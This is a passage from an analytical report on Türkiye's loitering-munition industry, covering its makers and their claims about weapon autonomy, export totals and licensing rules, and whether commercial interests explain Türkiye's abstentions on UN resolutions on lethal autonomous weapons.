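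Türkiye was helping Libya's UN-recognised government, but the Panel did not treat this as an exemption from the embargo. It also considered the argument that a 2015 resolution urging states to combat terrorism justified military deployments that the Libyan government had approved. The Panel thought the embargo took precedence because the Security Council had imposed it under its binding Chapter VII powers.

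The Panel found that several states besides Türkiye had broken the embargo. The United Arab Emirates, Russia, Jordan and others had done so in support of Haftar, and the United States had done so by flying a captured Pantsir out of Libya. The Panel concluded that the embargo was "totally ineffective".

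## Türkiye's loitering-munition industry and its exports

STM says it first exported the Kargu in 2021, the year the Panel published its finding on the embargo, and that more than ten countries had bought the drone by 2024. At least five Turkish companies now make or are developing loitering munitions. Baykar advertises more autonomy for its newest models than STM now claims for the Kargu.

### The makers and the state

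STM also sells the Alpagu, a fixed-wing munition that weighs less than 2 kg and has a range of 8 km, according to STM's *KARGU and ALPAGU Head to Europe* (2026). STM and the missile maker Roketsan developed the much larger Alpagut, which can be launched from drones, helicopters, vehicles and ships. The Alpagut has an 11 kg warhead and can fly for more than an hour, according to Roketsan's product page, *ALPAGUT*. STM showed three newer models at SAHA Expo, an Istanbul arms fair, in May 2026. According to Azman's *SAHA EXPO 2026* (2026), one of them, the Kuzgun, can fly more than 1,000 km, and another, the Tırpan, is for attacking enemy drone operators.

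Baykar, the maker of the TB-2, entered this market publicly in spring 2026 with two long-range weapons, the K2 and the smaller Sivrisinek ("mosquito"). Baykar (2026) puts the Sivrisinek's range at over 1,000 km. Roketsan has a jet-powered munition, the Eren, for use against slow drones and lightly armoured vehicles. Lentatek makes the Kargı, which attacks air-defence radars and grew out of an attempt to build a domestic equivalent of Israel's Harop, according to TurDef's *LENTATEK Announces Export Deal for KARGI Loitering Munition*. A smaller firm, Dönmezoğlu Bilişim, supplies the Turkish army with the Bazna munition.

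The state owns STM, but Baykar is private and says it has paid for all its projects itself. The state also buys the industry's products, both old and new. The Turkish armed forces have had the Kargu since 2018, and the state defence-industry agency, the SSB, signed a contract with STM for the Tırpan during the 2026 fair. The state research council, TÜBİTAK, supported Lentatek's work on the Kargı.

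The government promotes the industry too. Five ministries, including defence and foreign affairs, backed the fair, according to TÜBİTAK MAM, one of the council's research centres. The foreign ministry therefore helps to market the industry while its diplomats discuss rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva. In January 2026 the head of the SSB, Haluk Görgün, said the agency would start selling arms directly to other governments, according to Yeni Şafak (2026).

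### What the makers say about autonomy

The makers describe the operator's role quite differently. The Eren entry comes from Defense Mirror's *After Russia, Turkey Announces 100Km Loitering Munition*, and the other entries come from the companies.

| Weapon | Maker | Advertised functions | Operator's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu, Alpagu | STM | Image processing; the Kargu can also fly in swarms | Controls target detection and engagement |
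| Alpagut | Roketsan and STM | Detects, recognises and tracks targets, then attacks autonomously | Must approve the attack |
| Eren | Roketsan | AI-supported seeker | Can watch the target, steer the weapon and abort the dive |
| K2, Sivrisinek | Baykar | Automatic target detection and strike; swarm flight | Not stated |

STM's wording is now far more cautious than in its 2020 and 2021 advertising. But the GGE chair's test is based on what a system can do, and a promise about how a weapon operates does not show what its software could do under other settings.

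Roketsan says the Alpagut circles, looks for targets and evaluates them while sending live video to the operator, then attacks once the operator approves. Roketsan also advertises a "fire and forget" ability, which is compatible with operator approval if the weapon needs no further help afterwards. EDR Magazine's *Alpagut successfully launched from Akinci UCAV* (2025) reports a test at sea in which the Alpagut identified and evaluated its target autonomously before diving. If the weapon cannot attack without a person's approval, it probably falls outside the GGE's characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons. Roketsan does not say whether a customer could switch off the approval step.

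Baykar makes the boldest claims about autonomous targeting, but its account of a demonstration on 17 April 2026 does not fully support them. Five K2s and ten Sivrisineks flew in formation and navigated without satellite signals. Baykar says they also demonstrated automatic target detection and automatic strike. However, the dives it describes were on "designated coordinates", which someone had presumably chosen beforehand. Baykar gives no example of the software finding a target and attacking it.

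A weapon can also pick its own targets with little or no AI. The Kargı waits over hostile territory and homes in on radar signals, much as Israel's Harpy does. If its operator specifies only "radars" rather than a particular radar, the Kargı would seem to count as a LAWS under the chair's reading. Azman expects the Tırpan to home in on the radio signals of drone operators, so its targets would in effect be people, which could bring it under the ban that the ICRC recommends.

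### Export totals and foreign buyers

Türkiye's defence and aerospace exports more than quadrupled in five years. The annual figures below come from the Turkish Exporters Assembly (TİM), as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish defense and aerospace exports maintain uninterrupted growth* (2026).

| Year | Exports, billion US dollars |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.28 |
| 2021 | 3.23 |
| 2022 | 4.40 |
| 2023 | 5.55 |
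| 2024 | 6.74 |
| 2025 | 10.02 |

The SSB's figures are somewhat higher. Görgün put the 2025 total first at $10.05 billion and then, by the end of January 2026, at $10.54 billion, according to Daily Sabah (2026). On 3 December 2026 he announced exports of $9.3 billion for January to November, a quarter more than in the same months of 2025, and $11.85 billion for the last twelve months, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Savunma ve havacılık ihracatı 11 ayda 9,3 milyar dolara ulaştı*.

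None of these totals separates out loitering munitions. The closest category is "weapons and ammunition", which GBP's *After a Momentous 2025, Turkish Defence Industry Set for Greater Heights* (2026) puts at $4.7 billion for 2025, but it is too broad to be a useful estimate. Baykar alone exported $2.2 billion that year, more than a fifth of the TİM total. The export agreements it lists are for its larger armed drones, the TB-2 and the Akıncı, which return from their missions. Loitering munitions may therefore be a small part of the trade by value.

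Two foreign governments have confirmed that they have Turkish loitering munitions or similar drones. Azerbaijan's defence ministry released a video in June 2024 of a Kargu in a military exercise (Binnie, *Kargu loitering munition used in Azerbaijan exercise*). In October 2025, Kosovo received thousands of Skydagger drones under a contract it had signed with Baykar in December 2024 (Office of the Prime Minister of Kosovo, *Kosovo Security Force Equipped with Thousands of Skydagger Kamikaze Combat Drones*, 2025). The Skydagger is a first-person-view drone, which a pilot normally flies into the target using video from its camera. It is similar to a loitering munition but cheaper, and it raises fewer questions about autonomy.

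Other contracts are known only from the sellers, who have not named the buyers:

- STM signed two contracts in 2025 for Kargus with armour-piercing warheads.
- In January 2026 STM announced its first European sale of the Kargu and Alpagu, to a country that belongs to both NATO and the EU and will mount them on armoured vehicles.
- STM says that it signed the first export order for the Alpagu in 2023.
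- Lentatek has announced an export deal for its loitering munitions.

STM's broader claims are harder to check. It has not published a list of the "more than 10 countries" using the Kargu. Its newer figure of 15 countries covers all its drones, including unarmed ones, so it does not show that the Kargu has gained more buyers. Sightings are even weaker evidence of sales. TurDef's *Baykar Demonstrates Sivrisinek and K2 Kamikaze UAVs* says observers had spotted the Sivrisinek in Pakistan, Ukraine and Albania before Baykar unveiled it, but this does not establish that any of the three countries bought it.

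### Who licenses exports

The defence ministry licenses arms exports under Law 5201 of 2004. Türkiye explained the procedure to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe in *Turkey's Policy, Practices and Procedures for the Export of Conventional Arms* (2018). A company must submit the contract, the product's specifications and a certificate from the receiving state identifying the end user. The ministry then decides case by case, considering UN embargoes, Türkiye's commitments under export control regimes and the likely effect on regional or global stability. The general staff and the foreign ministry also help supervise transfers. The government issued 959 export licences in 2017.

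Members of parliament from the governing side have proposed a bill that would make the foreign ministry's approval the first step, according to TurDef. Whether parliament passed the bill is unconfirmed.

Türkiye signed the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets common standards for arms transfers, on 2 July 2013 but does not appear to have ratified it. In 2018 it told the OSCE that ratification was under way, but in its *Statement by the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Türkiye* (2025) it still mentioned only its signature. Only Vanuatu and Ecuador have joined the treaty since then, according to the treaty secretariat's August 2026 figures in *Status of Participation* (Solmirano, 2026). In the 2025 statement, Türkiye also urged the treaty's parties to meet their obligations, which it had not itself accepted, by halting arms transfers to Israel.

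Türkiye also told the First Committee in October 2025 that it belongs to "all export control regimes", which are informal groups of supplier states that agree on lists of goods to control. The two most relevant to loitering munitions are the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms, and the Missile Technology Control Regime, which covers missiles and long-range drones. Turkish licensing incorporates both regimes' lists, according to the defence ministry's notice for 2023, Millî Savunma Bakanlığı's *5201 Sayılı Kanun Gereğince Kontrole Tâbi Tutulacak Harp Araç ve Gereçleri* (2022).

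These rules do little to address autonomy in choosing targets. The Arms Trade Treaty classifies weapons by type and requires states to assess what harm the recipient might do with them. The missile regime's main thresholds for drones are range and payload, so a Sivrisinek would attract attention for its 1,000 km range, regardless of how it selects targets. The licensing criteria Türkiye reported to the OSCE do not include autonomy, though whether the detailed Turkish control list mentions it is unconfirmed. Licensing officials could still consider autonomy when judging the risk of misuse, but the published criteria do not require them to check whether a Kargu can attack without human approval.

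### Do export interests explain the abstentions?

A binding treaty could restrict products that Turkish companies sell or hope to sell, and it could cost them more in future sales than in present ones. If the older Kargu and Alpagut work as their makers now describe them, a rule requiring a person to approve each target would barely affect them. Baykar's newer weapons are probably more exposed. TurDef estimates that the Sivrisinek can stay in the air for at least nine hours, so limits on the duration and area of autonomous operation could affect it directly.

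The voting pattern also fits an export motive. Crisis Group (2024) names Türkiye, China and Iran as new manufacturers in a drone market that the United States, Israel and Russia once dominated. All three newcomers abstained in every vote. But China and Iran may have had different reasons, and Saudi Arabia, the other state that abstained every time, is not among the manufacturers Crisis Group names.

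Germany, the best counterexample, voted yes in 2023, and in April 2026 its armed forces signed a contract for loitering munitions with Rheinmetall, a German company. Fiorenza, in *Bundeswehr orders FV-014 loitering munition from Rheinmetall*, reports an option for tens of thousands of them and a total value in the billions of euros. Supporting the resolution evidently did not stop Germany from building up the same kind of industry. South Korea, another large arms exporter, also voted yes. If export interests influenced Türkiye, it was probably because it worried about a later treaty.

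Some of the other abstainers had security concerns that had little to do with exports. Poland and the other eastern NATO members that abstained in 2024 presumably did not want to give up useful weapons when Russia was so close. Türkiye may have reasoned similarly. It has used the Kargu in counter-terrorism and cross-border operations, and would have grounds to resist limits on such weapons even if it exported none. Sales to Europe could even give Türkiye a reason to accept limits, because governments that support human control may want proof that an operator approves each strike.

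Turkish officials have not publicly linked the votes to exports. Görgün presents exports as a way to strengthen allies' defence and establish Türkiye as a reliable partner, which suggests that the government values them for influence as well as income. The independent outlet Al-Monitor (2026) describes Baykar's tests as part of "Ankara's push toward autonomous battlefield technologies". This is a judgement about industrial and military policy, and connecting it to the votes is an inference.

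Türkiye's objections in Geneva are better evidence of its motives than its votes are. Objecting most to rules on manufacturing, transfers and technology would suggest that it was concerned mainly about sales, while objecting to rules on use would suggest that it was concerned mainly about its own forces. Türkiye objected to both kinds of rules. Its reservation about industrial activity and source code in September 2026 is the most direct evidence of a commercial interest. But it spent more of that session on legal obligations, the definition of lethal autonomous weapons and the need for autonomy under jamming, which would all matter to the Turkish armed forces even without exports. The industry is a plausible reason for Türkiye's opposition to a treaty, but the evidence does not show that it is the main one.
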